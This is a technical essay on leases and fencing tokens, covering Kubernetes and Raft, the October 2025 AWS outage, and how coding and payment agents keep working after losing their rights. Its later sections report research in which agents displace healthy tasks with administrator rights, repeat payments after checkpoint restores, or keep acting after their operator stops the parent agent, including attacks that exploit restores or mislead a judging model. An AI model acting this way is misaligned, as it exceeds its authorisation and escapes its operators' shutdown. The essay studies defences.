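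A slow reply can use up the remaining margin and leave two leaders, even if both clocks are accurate and neither program pauses. Suppose the API server records a renewal immediately but its reply takes 5 seconds to arrive. The leader begins its next round at 7 seconds and, if it has lost contact by then, keeps trying until 17 seconds. Another copy that saw the renewal at once can take over at 15 seconds, so there can be two leaders for 2 seconds. Lease holders in V avoided this by counting the term from when they sent the request.

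The leader must also stop its work when it gives up leadership. The library signals the program but does not wait for the work to finish. The main controller program in Kubernetes exits, which stops new requests but does not cancel those already sent. An optional setting releases the lease early when a leader shuts down, but the documentation warns that two processes may overlap if the protected work has not finished before the release.

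The record includes a count of leader transitions, which rises when a different copy of the program takes over. This count could serve as a fencing token, but the library does not attach it to the leader's requests. The count also resets to zero if someone deletes the record, and it does not rise when a program restarts under the same name.

*KEP-4355*, a newer Kubernetes scheme, lets a central controller choose the leader from a list of candidates, which renew their candidacies every 300 seconds. The controller has its own lease so that only one copy of it is active. The scheme can make handovers more orderly, but it does not add fencing.

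### How a Raft leader answers reads locally

etcd's replicas use Raft, in which an elected leader adds each change to a log and copies it to the others. A change is committed once a majority has it. As in Chubby, a leader that a partition has cut off may return old data if it answers reads from its own copy. When Jepsen first tested etcd, in 2014, version 0.4.1 did this by default. Since version 3.0 of its API, etcd has by default confirmed reads with the other replicas.

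A lease can remove this extra communication, as Chubby's master lease does. In the usual Raft design, the leader renews its lease with heartbeats and counts the lease period from when it sent a heartbeat that a majority answered.

Raft leases are easy to implement incorrectly. In *LeaseGuard*, Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025) attribute this to the original description, which is only a few sentences long and has no code or formal specification. They cite faults in HashiCorp's Raft library that users reported in 2016 and a miscalculated timeout in etcd's library that a user reported in 2024. All of these could cause stale reads and were still open when they wrote. Elections are frequent enough for such faults to matter. MongoDB, where all three work, runs about 200,000 replica groups, and half of them hold an election in any week.

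LeaseGuard uses the log as the lease. Every log entry includes the time the leader created it, and a leader may answer reads without contacting the other replicas as long as its newest committed entry is younger than a fixed age, say 1 second. Suppose the leader commits an entry at 0 seconds and then loses contact with the other replicas, which elect a successor at 0.5 seconds. Raft elects only a replica that has every committed entry, so the successor has this one and can calculate its age. The successor accepts new writes and copies them to the other replicas, but commits none of them until the old entry is more than 1 second old. Until then, the old leader's answers stay up to date because no newer write has been committed.

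The new leader can also answer many reads during this wait. It does not know whether its predecessor committed the last few log entries, so it refuses reads that those entries would affect. In a test on three servers, 37 such entries remained after an election, and 9,930 of the 10,000 reads attempted during the half-second wait succeeded. With LeaseGuard, the same database handled about 10,000 writes a second, compared with about 1,000 when it confirmed every read with a majority.

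These early reads need clocks with a known maximum error. The test used Amazon servers whose clocks were accurate to within 50 microseconds. The rest of the design needs only timers with limited drift. If an error exceeds its assumed maximum, a client can get old data. Davis and colleagues also report that automatic checks of their first formal specification did not reveal the problem of the uncertain entries, because the specification combined several steps into one.

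Reads confirmed with a majority can also be stale. To prevent this, the Raft library released with etcd 3.7 adds a unique identifier to the heartbeats that confirm a read. *Bodega* proposes extending leases so that replicas other than the leader can answer reads.

A Raft read lease does not need a separate fencing token. If a leader pauses after checking its lease, the read counts as happening at the time of the check, as in V. Its writes still need a majority, and replicas that have joined a newer epoch (a "term" in Raft) reject them. The replicas both grant the lease and are the resource it protects, whereas ZooKeeper, etcd and Kubernetes locks often protect a resource in another system.

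| Mechanism | Grantor | Renewal | Possible fencing token | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper lock | The ZooKeeper servers, which expire sessions | Any client request, or a ping when idle | The lock node's czxid, or its sequence number if the parent node is permanent | The outside resource |
| etcd lock | The etcd cluster, which deletes the lease's keys | Keep-alive messages | The lock key's creation revision | etcd, in transactions that include the condition; otherwise the outside resource |
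| Kubernetes leader election | The API server keeps the record; the waiting copies time the lease | The leader updates the record about every 2 seconds | The count of leader transitions, with the limits described above | The outside resource, after developers add the count to each request |
| Raft read lease | A majority of the replicas | Heartbeats, or new log entries in LeaseGuard | The epoch number, already part of Raft's messages | The replicas, automatically |

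## The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Engineers repaired DynamoDB in less than three hours, but many other AWS services depend on it, and some took much longer to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the end of the event at 2:20 PM the next day.

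The outage began when a worker that properly held a lock overwrote new data with old data. Later, many healthy servers lost their leases because the system that renewed the leases could not reach DynamoDB.

### How an old plan replaced a newer one

A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the service's network address in DNS. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread requests over many servers, and software automatically keeps their DNS records up to date. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and each one's share of the traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply these plans through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. The copies run independently in separate parts of the region, so updates can continue if one fails.

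Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later explained the system in a conference talk (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The Enactors take turns using a lock for each endpoint, or public DNS name. The lock is a kind of lease, stored as a DNS text record that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but a system that may have to repair DynamoDB cannot depend on it.

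An Enactor sends its changes to Route 53 in a batch, which either succeeds completely or changes nothing. The batch first deletes the lock record, specifying the contents the Enactor expects it to have, and then recreates it. If another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole batch. Route 53 therefore checks the lock in the same step as it makes the change.

An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in place only once, before it started on the list of endpoints, so the plan could become outdated while the Enactor was still applying it. On the night of the outage, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each failure. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint. The delayed Enactor then got the lock and wrote its old plan to DynamoDB's main endpoint.

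At about the same time, the faster Enactor was deleting plans much older than its own, a routine clean-up that limits the number of DNS records. It deleted the plan that had just become active, which left the endpoint with no addresses.

A fencing token that counted grants of the lock would not have prevented this, because the slow Enactor had the most recent grant and its token would have been the highest. Hazelcast's example of a client that returns with token 35 has the same weakness, since the client can hold the current lock while using old data.

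### A check at the point of writing

The plan's number shows how old the data is, and the Enactors could have protected that number in the same way as the lock. Another text record could hold the number of the active plan. An Enactor would read this record, confirm that its own plan is newer, and then send a batch that deletes the record with the value it read, creates one with the new number and installs the plan. If another Enactor had installed a plan in the meantime, the deletion would fail and the batch would change nothing.

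The table compares this design with what happened. The plan numbers are invented, and most come from Howard's talk.

| Step | What happened | With the plan number checked in the same batch |
|---|---|---|
| The slow Enactor picks up plan 110 | It finds plan 109 in place, so 110 passes the check | The same |
| It waits for the lock while another Enactor installs plan 145 | The result of its check is now out of date | The number record changes to 145 |
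| It gets the lock and tries to install plan 110 | Route 53 accepts the batch, and 110 replaces 145 | Route 53 rejects the batch because the record no longer contains 109 |
| The other Enactor cleans up old plans | It deletes 110, and the endpoint has no addresses | It deletes 110, which no endpoint is using |
| An Enactor tries to install plan 146 | The update fails, and so does every later one | 146 replaces 145 |

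With this check, the active plan's number could only increase. Once every endpoint used plan 145, a clean-up that deleted only much older plans could not remove an active one. However, operators may sometimes want to restore an older plan, so the clean-up should also confirm, in the same step as the deletion, that no endpoint is using the plan.

Two public models of the fault support the idea that atomic steps would have prevented it. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) built a simplified version of the system and used a program to search the possible orders of events. In the failure it found, one Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, a slower one applies plan 3, and the first then deletes plan 3. Making the problematic statements atomic fixed the model. Demirbas (2025) adapted this work in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*.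 The adapted model showed no fault when an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in a single step, but the fault appeared when these were three separate steps.

Both models rely on assumptions about details that AWS had not published. Making the Enactor's whole job atomic would also be slow, because the Enactors would have to wait for each other. A check within the batch avoids most of that waiting, since it makes only the comparison and the change atomic.

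AWS made its own formal model after the outage. According to Surfing Complexity (2025), the model showed that the original design did not have this fault and that later incremental changes had introduced it. A formal check of the original design would therefore not have found the fault.

### Why the endpoint stayed empty

The next plan should soon have restored the addresses. But each update also saved the previously active plan in a rollback record, so that operators could return to it quickly. The previous plan no longer existed, and the Enactor's code could not handle that. Because the rollback record was part of the same batch, the whole update failed, and no Enactor could install a new plan.

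Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the real bug was the Enactors' inability to recover from a missing plan, and that the race between them only exposed it. Accidentally deleting the active plan by hand could have caused the same outage. Howard also thinks that DynamoDB would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had been able to continue. An atomic check would have prevented this deletion, but the Enactors would still have needed a way to recover if the plan was deleted some other way.

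Engineers identified DNS as the source of the problem at 12:38 AM. Hundreds of alarms had gone off, and the team needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of the team's repair tools depended on a working Enactor. Operators restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the fault began, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their cached DNS records expired.

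### Leases that expired together

By then, a problem had built up in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, or instances. A subsystem called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) manages the physical servers that run the instances. It keeps a lease for each physical server and must complete a state check with the server every few minutes to maintain it. AWS does not specify which side grants the lease. EC2 will not start new instances on a server without one.

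The state checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM. The physical servers could still run instances, but their leases gradually expired because DWFM could not complete the checks. The table gives the main events in Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | State checks begin to fail |
| 11:48 PM to 2:24 AM | Leases gradually expire across the region |
| 2:25 AM | DynamoDB recovers, and DWFM starts to re-establish the leases |
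| 4:14 AM | After other attempts fail, engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting selected DWFM machines |
| 5:28 AM | Every physical server has a lease again, and some new instances start |
| 6:21 AM | The system that configures networks for new instances slows down under a backlog |
| 10:36 AM | Network configuration is back to its normal speed |
| 11:23 AM | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
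| 1:50 PM | EC2 is working normally |

Existing instances kept running normally because the lease was needed to change an instance, not to keep it running. Customers who tried to start new instances received errors such as "insufficient capacity", although the physical servers were still there.

Re-establishing the leases took 3 hours and 3 minutes, longer than the DynamoDB fault that had ended them. Engineers needed the first 1 hour and 49 minutes to find a way to get DWFM working again. DWFM had so many servers to handle that attempts to set up leases timed out before they finished. It then queued more attempts, which added to the load. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and acknowledges that it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

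### Why retries can prevent recovery

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager handles 10,000 servers and can complete 50 state checks a second. Each server needs a check every 5 minutes, which comes to about 33 checks a second, so the manager normally has spare capacity.

After an outage, all 10,000 servers need new leases at once, and each attempt has a time limit of one minute. The manager completes 3,000 checks in the first minute. The other 7,000 time out, and 7,000 new attempts join the queue behind them. If the manager still works through the expired attempts, it takes another 140 seconds to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then. The manager stays fully busy but sets up no more leases. The 3,000 servers that got leases then lose them, because their next renewals join the end of the same queue.

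If the manager started only 3,000 attempts a minute, all 10,000 servers would have leases after 200 seconds. It would need no extra capacity, only a limit on how many attempts are waiting at once. The steps AWS took at 4:14 AM had a similar effect, because the throttling reduced new work and the restarts cleared old attempts from the queues.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) studies failures that continue after their original cause has gone. In one of its simulations, a server can handle 35 requests in each time step and normally receives 30. Clients repeat any request unanswered for four steps. The server recovers from a small surge, but after a larger one it stays overloaded even when new requests fall back to 30. This happens because it spends much of its time answering repeats of requests it has already served.

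One solution Farahbakhsh and colleagues give is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failure. Another is for the server to handle original requests before repeats. The second would probably help EC2 less, because after a mass expiry even first attempts can exceed the time limit. They also note that, in published reports, only drastic measures such as restarts have ended such a failure.

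### An earlier case in 2015

Simultaneous renewals had already caused an outage in the same region on 20 September 2015, which AWS describes in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. DynamoDB's storage servers regularly had to confirm with a central service which parts of the database they were responsible for. This assignment, which AWS calls a membership, worked much like a lease because a server that could not confirm it in time stopped accepting requests and tried again.

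At 2:19 AM, a brief network fault made many servers request their assignments at once. A popular new feature had greatly enlarged some of these assignments, so the central service already needed almost all the time allowed to process them. The simultaneous requests pushed it past the limit. Servers unaffected by the fault then also failed to renew their assignments, and some that had just succeeded failed the next time. About 55 per cent of customer requests to DynamoDB failed.

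Operators tried to add capacity, but the central service was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 AM they paused requests to it, which reduced the load enough to add capacity, and by 7:10 AM most customers could work normally. AWS then planned to make the servers renew less often, give them more time for each renewal, and split the central service so that each part handled only some of the servers.

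Losing the right to act did more immediate damage in 2015 than in 2025 because the storage servers stopped serving data, whereas EC2's instances kept running. The storage servers had good reason to stop, since one with an outdated assignment might return the wrong data. When existing work can continue harmlessly, a lease can be restricted to controlling new work.

### When the renewal service is the fault

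If every renewal depends on the same service, its failure can cause thousands of healthy holders to lose their leases. When almost all holders miss their renewals together, a failure of the shared service is a more likely cause than thousands of separate crashes.

Longer leases would have helped EC2 only if they had about 2 hours and 37 minutes left to run, enough to outlast the DynamoDB fault. With terms that long, a lease on a crashed server could also remain valid for hours. A 45-second grace period like Chubby's would have been far too short. Chubby also stops its session timers when the master crashes, whereas EC2's leases continued to expire while DynamoDB was down.

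An automatic response to expiry can cause further damage. Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, replaces a machine when its credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired on some machines, but EC2 could not supply replacements, so the groups they belonged to became unavailable. At 6:45 AM, engineers acted to stop the backlog of replacements from growing. They restored the last of these groups at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the official end of the event.

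### Changes AWS announced

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region and promised to fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them back on. Howard reported that his team had fixed and tested the code by 22 October and that the automation was running again in all regions by 28 October. DynamoDB is also moving towards separate cells, each with its own DNS name and management system, so that a bad update affects fewer customers.

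For EC2, AWS announced more tests of how DWFM recovers its leases. It also promised to improve throttling in the systems that distribute data within EC2 by basing limits on queue length. AWS's network load balancers had removed healthy machines from service because of misleading health checks, so AWS is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when these checks fail. A similar limit could be useful for leases, to restrict what automatic systems do when many leases expire at once.

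The announced changes do not include longer EC2 leases or state checks that work without DynamoDB. Another long DynamoDB outage could therefore still make the leases expire, and EC2 would again depend on DWFM to re-establish them all.

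## AI agents whose work is reassigned after a lease expires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, such as editing a file, running a test or sending a request to another service. An organisation that runs many coding agents may use a scheduler that leases each task to an agent. The agent renews its lease while it makes progress. If the renewals stop, the lease expires and the scheduler then gives the task to another agent.

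After the lease expires, the scheduler cannot determine whether the first agent has stopped, just as the lock service could not determine this for worker A. The agent may still be running and about to change the shared code.

### Work item W-311

In her August 2026 monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak describes such a reassignment, in which the scheduler moves task W-311 from worker A to worker B. A has not crashed and receives no notice that it lost the task, so it submits its change as usual.

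Jarmak argues that a lease's expiry establishes only that the scheduler may give the work to another worker. The previous worker, A, is now a stale holder and may still be running.

Her solution is to use an ownership epoch as a fencing token. The scheduler raises the epoch each time it reassigns the task, so if A received W-311 at epoch 1, B receives it at epoch 2. Every change to a shared target carries its worker's epoch, and the target rejects A's late change because 1 is out of date. The target may be the head of a branch (the newest version of the code in one line of development), the record of finished tasks, or the software that sends requests to outside services.

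Having the scheduler check the epoch before A starts work is not enough, because A can lose the task after that check. If a target cannot check epochs, a gateway in front of it must do so, and the agents must not be able to bypass the gateway.

Hazelcast's rule for fencing tokens also applies here, so B should register its epoch with the shared code repository before reading anything.

The record of epochs must survive the failure of any worker. Jarmak thinks a single durable database is enough for a modest number of agents, so ZooKeeper or a consensus protocol is not always needed. She also gives each attempt at a task its own number, so that a late report from an expired attempt cannot overwrite the result of a successful retry.

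### What the current epoch entitles a worker to

B's change carries the current epoch, which shows only that the scheduler assigned W-311 to B most recently. The code may still fail its tests or solve the wrong problem, so the repository should not accept the change on the basis of the epoch alone. Jarmak therefore treats the current epoch as a right to have the change evaluated. An agent's own report can move its attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and the task is complete only when independent evidence confirms the result.

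B may also have worked from outdated code. Two agents can hold valid leases on different tasks and edit different files that implement the same interface, so their changes can fail when combined even if each works alone. Jarmak's task records include the version of the code each attempt started from and the parts the agent expects to affect. The AWS outage began with a similar fault, when an Enactor that properly held the lock installed an old plan.

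The argument for epoch checks rests on this reasoning and on the precedent of Chubby's sequencers, not on measurements of coding agents. Jarmak proposes testing a scheduler by exposing it to outdated task statuses, completions that arrive after reassignment, and restarts in the middle of work. The method comes from Sieve, a 2022 tool that found bugs in mature Kubernetes controllers by altering what they could observe.

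### A payment that completes late

A repository can reject a stale change because it controls its own contents, but it cannot recall an email or cancel a payment that A has already sent. B may send both again when it restarts the task.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for agents that share a budget. In its main example, a user authorises two payments, and a coordinating agent assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply is lost, and the controller that manages the budget has to decide what to do with A's share.

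| Event | If the controller refunds after a timeout | If the controller waits for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A's reply fails to arrive | A's share appears unspent | A's share stays charged as uncertain |
| The timeout expires | The share returns to the coordinator, and B can use it | Nothing changes |
| B tries to make another payment | The payment succeeds | The ledger refuses, because no share is free |
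| A's first payment completes | Three payments on a budget of two | Two payments on a budget of two |

No choice of timeout solves this. When the timeout expires, the controller cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one that happened but whose reply is late. A refund is correct in the first case and causes overspending in the second.

Raising A's epoch does not show whether A's payment went through either. The payment gateway will then reject any request from A that it has not yet accepted, but a request it accepted earlier can still complete. Zhu and Wang use the epoch to exclude old workers, but "never as evidence that the previous effect did not happen".

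### Evidence before a refund

Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a worker must reserve the most that a request could cost before sending it. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Units in transit are moving from one worker's ledger to another's. Reserved units belong to a request that the worker has recorded but cannot yet send. They enter quarantine just before the request becomes sendable, and stay there while its outcome is uncertain. Committed units are spent, and forfeited units are those the operator has permanently given up.

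Suppose a worker has 100 dollars and wants to make a call that costs at most 40. The ledger first reserves the 40 dollars and then quarantines them, leaving 60 available. If a receipt shows that the call cost 25 dollars, the ledger commits 25 and makes the other 15 available again. If no reply arrives, all 40 remain in quarantine. A crash after the quarantine but before the call can tie up money for a request that was never sent. Zhu and Wang accept this because sending the request first could produce a payment that the ledger had not charged to the budget.

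The full 40 dollars can be returned in two cases. The first is if the worker's ledger proves that the request never became sendable. The second is if the gateway provides a signed certificate that it never accepted this exact request and that it now enforces a higher epoch, which prevents it from accepting the request later. The certificate must cover both points because the gateway could have accepted the request before the higher epoch took effect. An agent's statement that nothing happened does not count as evidence.

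A replacement worker can receive the rest of A's budget only after every gateway enforces the new epoch and every transfer and payment that A started has a final outcome. If evidence of an outcome never arrives, the operator can forfeit the uncertain amount and release the rest. A receipt that arrives later goes into the record but does not free any money.

This gives up the guarantee that leases provide most easily, which is that the leased right eventually becomes available again. A task can safely return to the queue when its lease expires, but the money A may have spent on it can stay in quarantine indefinitely. Similarly, workers that need to spend during a partition must divide the budget in advance, and one that uses up its share has to stop even if another has money left.

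The protocol also needs a payment service that recognises repeated requests, answers queries about earlier ones and enforces the maximum charge. A customer's ledger cannot guarantee the limit if the provider reveals the cost only afterwards and can charge more than the reserved amount. It also cannot limit spending by an agent that has its own credentials and bypasses the gateway.

### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

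Zhu and Wang used only synthetic tests, in which a fixed program rather than a language model generated the agents' decisions. The tests covered accounting and recovery but not the quality of the agents' work.

A model checker explored all 16,592 distinct states of a small version of the protocol, with two workers and two units of budget, and found no violation. When Zhu and Wang changed the rules to allow a refund after a timeout, the checker found a failure within a few steps. The model cannot test whether the same unit could end up in two places, because it gives each unit a single location by design. Zhu and Wang rely on a written proof to rule that out.

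They also built a prototype with two processes, each with its own database, and killed the processes at awkward moments, such as after a payment but before the reply. An independent program checked the records of ten test cases, which included nine forced crashes, and found no violation. When they enabled timeout refunds, the checker detected the overspending. The prototype did not cover transfers of budget between ledgers, so the evidence for those comes from the proof and the small models.

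### A restored agent writes a new request

When a program can't tell whether a payment went through, it commonly repeats the request with the same reference number. The bank recognises the number and pays only once. This works if the program sends the same request again, which a language model may not do.

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. Restoring a checkpoint erases the agent's memory of its later actions but does not reverse their effects. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that generates a reference number, transfers 500 dollars to Bob, and then asks Bob's service to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number.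 The bank treats this as a separate payment, so Bob receives 1,000 dollars.

Bob could do this deliberately, and each crash would bring him another payment. An auditor might not notice, because every transfer has its own valid reference. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output does not reliably prevent the problem, because hardware rounding differences can still change the text.

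Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. All 10 runs with a restored checkpoint produced duplicates, compared with none of the 10 runs without one. The failure is therefore easy to produce in that setting, but ten runs with one model and simulated services are not enough to estimate how often real agents pay twice. The wider problem appears to be common. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or irreversible tool actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

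They also tested single-use approvals. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. An employee then restores the agent to its state just before the deletion and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still has the approval and doesn't remember using it. If the server checks only the approval's signature, it accepts the request, as it did in both trials. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

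In the test, the model generated the payment's reference number. An ordinary program could solve part of the problem by generating the number instead, saving it outside the checkpoint and attaching it to every retry. Jarmak likewise recommends that, for reassigned work, the first worker record its intended action under a fixed identity before acting, and that its replacement retry under the same identity. The system still has to distinguish a retry from a different action, which is difficult when the model has changed the wording and harder when a second agent takes over and writes its requests from scratch.

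Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence for this decision, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log irreversible actions. After a restore, a second, smaller language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times but not the amount or the recipient. If the request meant the same as before, ACRFence would return the old result without repeating the action. If it differed, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. ACRFence would also warn the agent before it used an approval a second time. Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request, including one written to mislead it. A later paper on resuming interrupted workflows, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), addresses the same two attacks with a similar remedy.

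A budget ledger would limit the damage in the meantime. If the user had authorised only 500 dollars and the ledger were stored outside the checkpoint, the first payment would still be on record and the second would fail. With a limit of 5,000 dollars, both would go through, because Zhu and Wang's protocol caps total spending but does not detect a reworded duplicate.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it. *Nexus* (2026), a platform from Nexilume Research for running agents in the cloud and on local devices, keeps a log of completed operations. In its developers' tests, killing a worker led to six duplicate additions per interrupted task without the log and none with it. The log added an average of 0.933 seconds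 when nothing failed. It does not help if the worker crashes after an action but before recording it. In that case, Nexus retries automatically only if the service that received the action can recognise duplicates.

### When the silent holder is healthy

Besides the danger from an old holder that carries on, an expired lease can expose a healthy holder to harm from the next one. If a scheduler wrongly reassigns W-311, A's work is wasted. If an agent takes over a network port or file that a running program depends on, it may stop that program.

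*LeaseGuard: Incumbent-Preserving Admission Control for Privileged LLM Agents* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second case. The system is unrelated to the Raft design of the same name. An agent with administrator rights can often finish a new task by killing an existing one, and the operating system permits this because it checks only whether the agent may run the command. LeaseGuard also checks whether the new task may displace the old one.

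Each protected resource has a renewable lease that names the task using it and includes a test of whether that task is healthy. Before an agent's action runs, a fixed program called the broker works out which resource the action would affect, even if the agent used another name for it. The broker then checks the lease, the task's health and the likely effect of the action. If the action would harm a healthy task, the broker can limit the action, suggest an alternative, make the agent wait, or refuse the action. Deliberately displacing a task requires a signed permission that can be used only once and only for that resource.

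The benchmark consists of 60 invented conflicts, such as two tasks that need the same file name or more capacity than the machine has. Each is paired with a similar case that has no conflict. Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran them all in isolated containers with two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B. The table combines both models' results on the cases with a conflict, which gives 120 runs for each method.

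| Method | Displaced a healthy task | Completed the new task | Completed the new task and kept the old one running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| A prompt asking the model to preserve existing tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| A fixed list of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| A lock that admits one request at a time | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

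The lock made no difference because it only ordered requests and did not record who was using the resource. The list of forbidden operations protected existing tasks mainly by blocking new ones. Much of LeaseGuard's advantage came from its suggested alternatives, which let the agent finish the new task in 73 of the 81 runs where it tried one. The broker's decision took less than a millisecond, but trying an alternative required another call to the model, which took about 1 second with Granite and 3 seconds with Qwen.

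The mechanism worked in a narrow test. The two models chose from a fixed list of actions prepared for each case, and both are far smaller than the models in leading coding agents. A larger model might follow the prompt better, so the 73.3 per cent is weak evidence of how such agents would behave. LeaseGuard's zero depends less on the model, because the broker makes the decision, but it requires every action to pass through the broker. An agent with direct access to an administrator's command line could bypass the broker.

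Further tests exposed two weaknesses. In the first version, an agent could displace a task by giving that task's identifier as its own. The second version prevents this by also checking the identity of whoever is running the task. However, LeaseGuard still allows another agent to destroy a healthy task that misses a renewal and loses its lease, because the broker uses the health test only while the lease is active. A failure of a shared renewal service, like the one at AWS, could therefore leave every healthy task unprotected at once. Zhu, Yang and colleagues suggest more reliable renewals, a grace period that takes account of the task's health, or a trusted supervisor that reports whether the task is still running. Any of these could delay recovering a resource from a task that has really crashed.

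A lease ends when nobody renews it, whatever the reason, so precise timing would not remove this weakness. Agents on Nexus register with a router under a lease, and the router stops sending them new requests as soon as the lease expires. A working agent that misses its renewal therefore loses its route just as a crashed one does, although it can register again. Separate health checks exclude agents that are temporarily unhealthy.

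## AI agents whose permissions lapse when a supervisor falls silent

A parent agent often starts sub-agents and gives each one credentials, which prove that it may use a service such as a code repository. If an operator stops the parent, the sub-agents may keep running with credentials that still work. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a program and then begins producing insecure code. The operator shuts the assistant down, but each sub-agent has an access token that lasts an hour, so all 50 can keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

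The operator could cancel the tokens, but the cancellation has to reach every service that accepts them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it reaches only some of them. They ran eight gateways, which check agents' requests before passing them to a tool, and two receivers, each responsible for forwarding cancellations to four gateways. One receiver stored the cancellation but could not forward it. The sender recorded a successful delivery, yet the four gateways behind that receiver allowed 112 of the 225 requests in every run. A sender therefore cannot treat receipt as proof that access has ended. The share of requests allowed follows from how Liu and colleagues divided them, so it does not indicate how often cancellations fail.

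A lease expires unless it is renewed, so no one has to cancel it. In Deochake's design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), the parent renews its child agents' credentials, so the operator only has to stop the parent for the children's permissions to lapse.

### What the parent signs and the service checks

A Chubby client keeps its session by sending heartbeats to the grantor. In HBHC, the parent is the grantor and sends heartbeats to its children. A child must show a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service.

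The design relies on digital signatures. An agent signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it.

1. The parent creates a private key and a credential for each child. The credential includes a short code calculated from the child's name and the parent's public heartbeat key, which ties the child to that parent.
2. The parent divides time into numbered intervals, usually of 10 seconds. In each interval it signs a code calculated from its public heartbeat key and the interval number, and sends the result to its children.
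3. When a child contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and returns both with its credential.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is not too old, that the parent's signature is genuine, that the credential belongs to a child of this parent, and that the child's own signature is valid.

The service needs only its own clock and the parent's public key, which it stored earlier. When the parent stops, its children receive no new heartbeats and cannot forge any. Their last heartbeat soon expires, and every service then refuses their requests without being notified of the shutdown.

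Unlike worker A, which had to stop itself when its lease expired, the sub-agents do not have to cooperate, because the service checks the heartbeat when each request arrives. A sub-agent that pauses until its heartbeat has expired is therefore refused when it resumes. The interval numbers cannot serve as fencing tokens, because they count time rather than changes of owner. If the operator starts a replacement parent at once, the old and new sub-agents can both work until the old heartbeats expire.

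These steps cover one parent and its children. In a deeper hierarchy, a coordinator could keep signing heartbeats for its own workers after the root agent has stopped. The service therefore has to check a recent heartbeat from every agent above the worker. Deochake notes that the number of signatures to check grows with depth.

### How long a child can continue

Let Δh be the length of an interval and W_max the greatest age a service accepts, with W_max a multiple of Δh. Suppose the parent stops at time t and its last heartbeat is number e. Interval e began at e·Δh, no later than t.

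The service accepts the heartbeat in interval e and for W_max/Δh further intervals. Acceptance therefore ends when the service's clock reads

e·Δh + W_max + Δh ≤ t + W_max + Δh

If the service's clock is behind the parent's by at most ε, this moment comes up to ε later in real time. The child can therefore continue after the shutdown for no longer than

W_max + Δh + ε

With Deochake's recommended interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, this comes to 40 seconds plus the clock error. For example, if the parent signs heartbeat 6 at 60 seconds and stops at 61 seconds, services accept the heartbeat during intervals 6 through 9. The child loses access at 100 seconds, which is 39 seconds after the parent stopped. If the parent had stopped at 69 seconds, the child would have kept access for 31 seconds.

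The bound starts when the parent stops. It does not include the time the operator needs to notice that something is wrong.

### Clocks and keys

V's leases could give the term as a duration, so only clock drift mattered. HBHC calculates its interval numbers from the time of day, so the parent and the service must also agree on the time, and a partition may prevent them from synchronising. Their clocks would diverge slowly. According to Deochake, an ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so two clocks drifting in opposite directions would add about 3.4 seconds a day to the bound.

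As with other leases, the effect of a larger clock error depends on its direction. In Deochake's tests, a child could continue for 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds slow. A fast clock makes the service refuse healthy agents too early.

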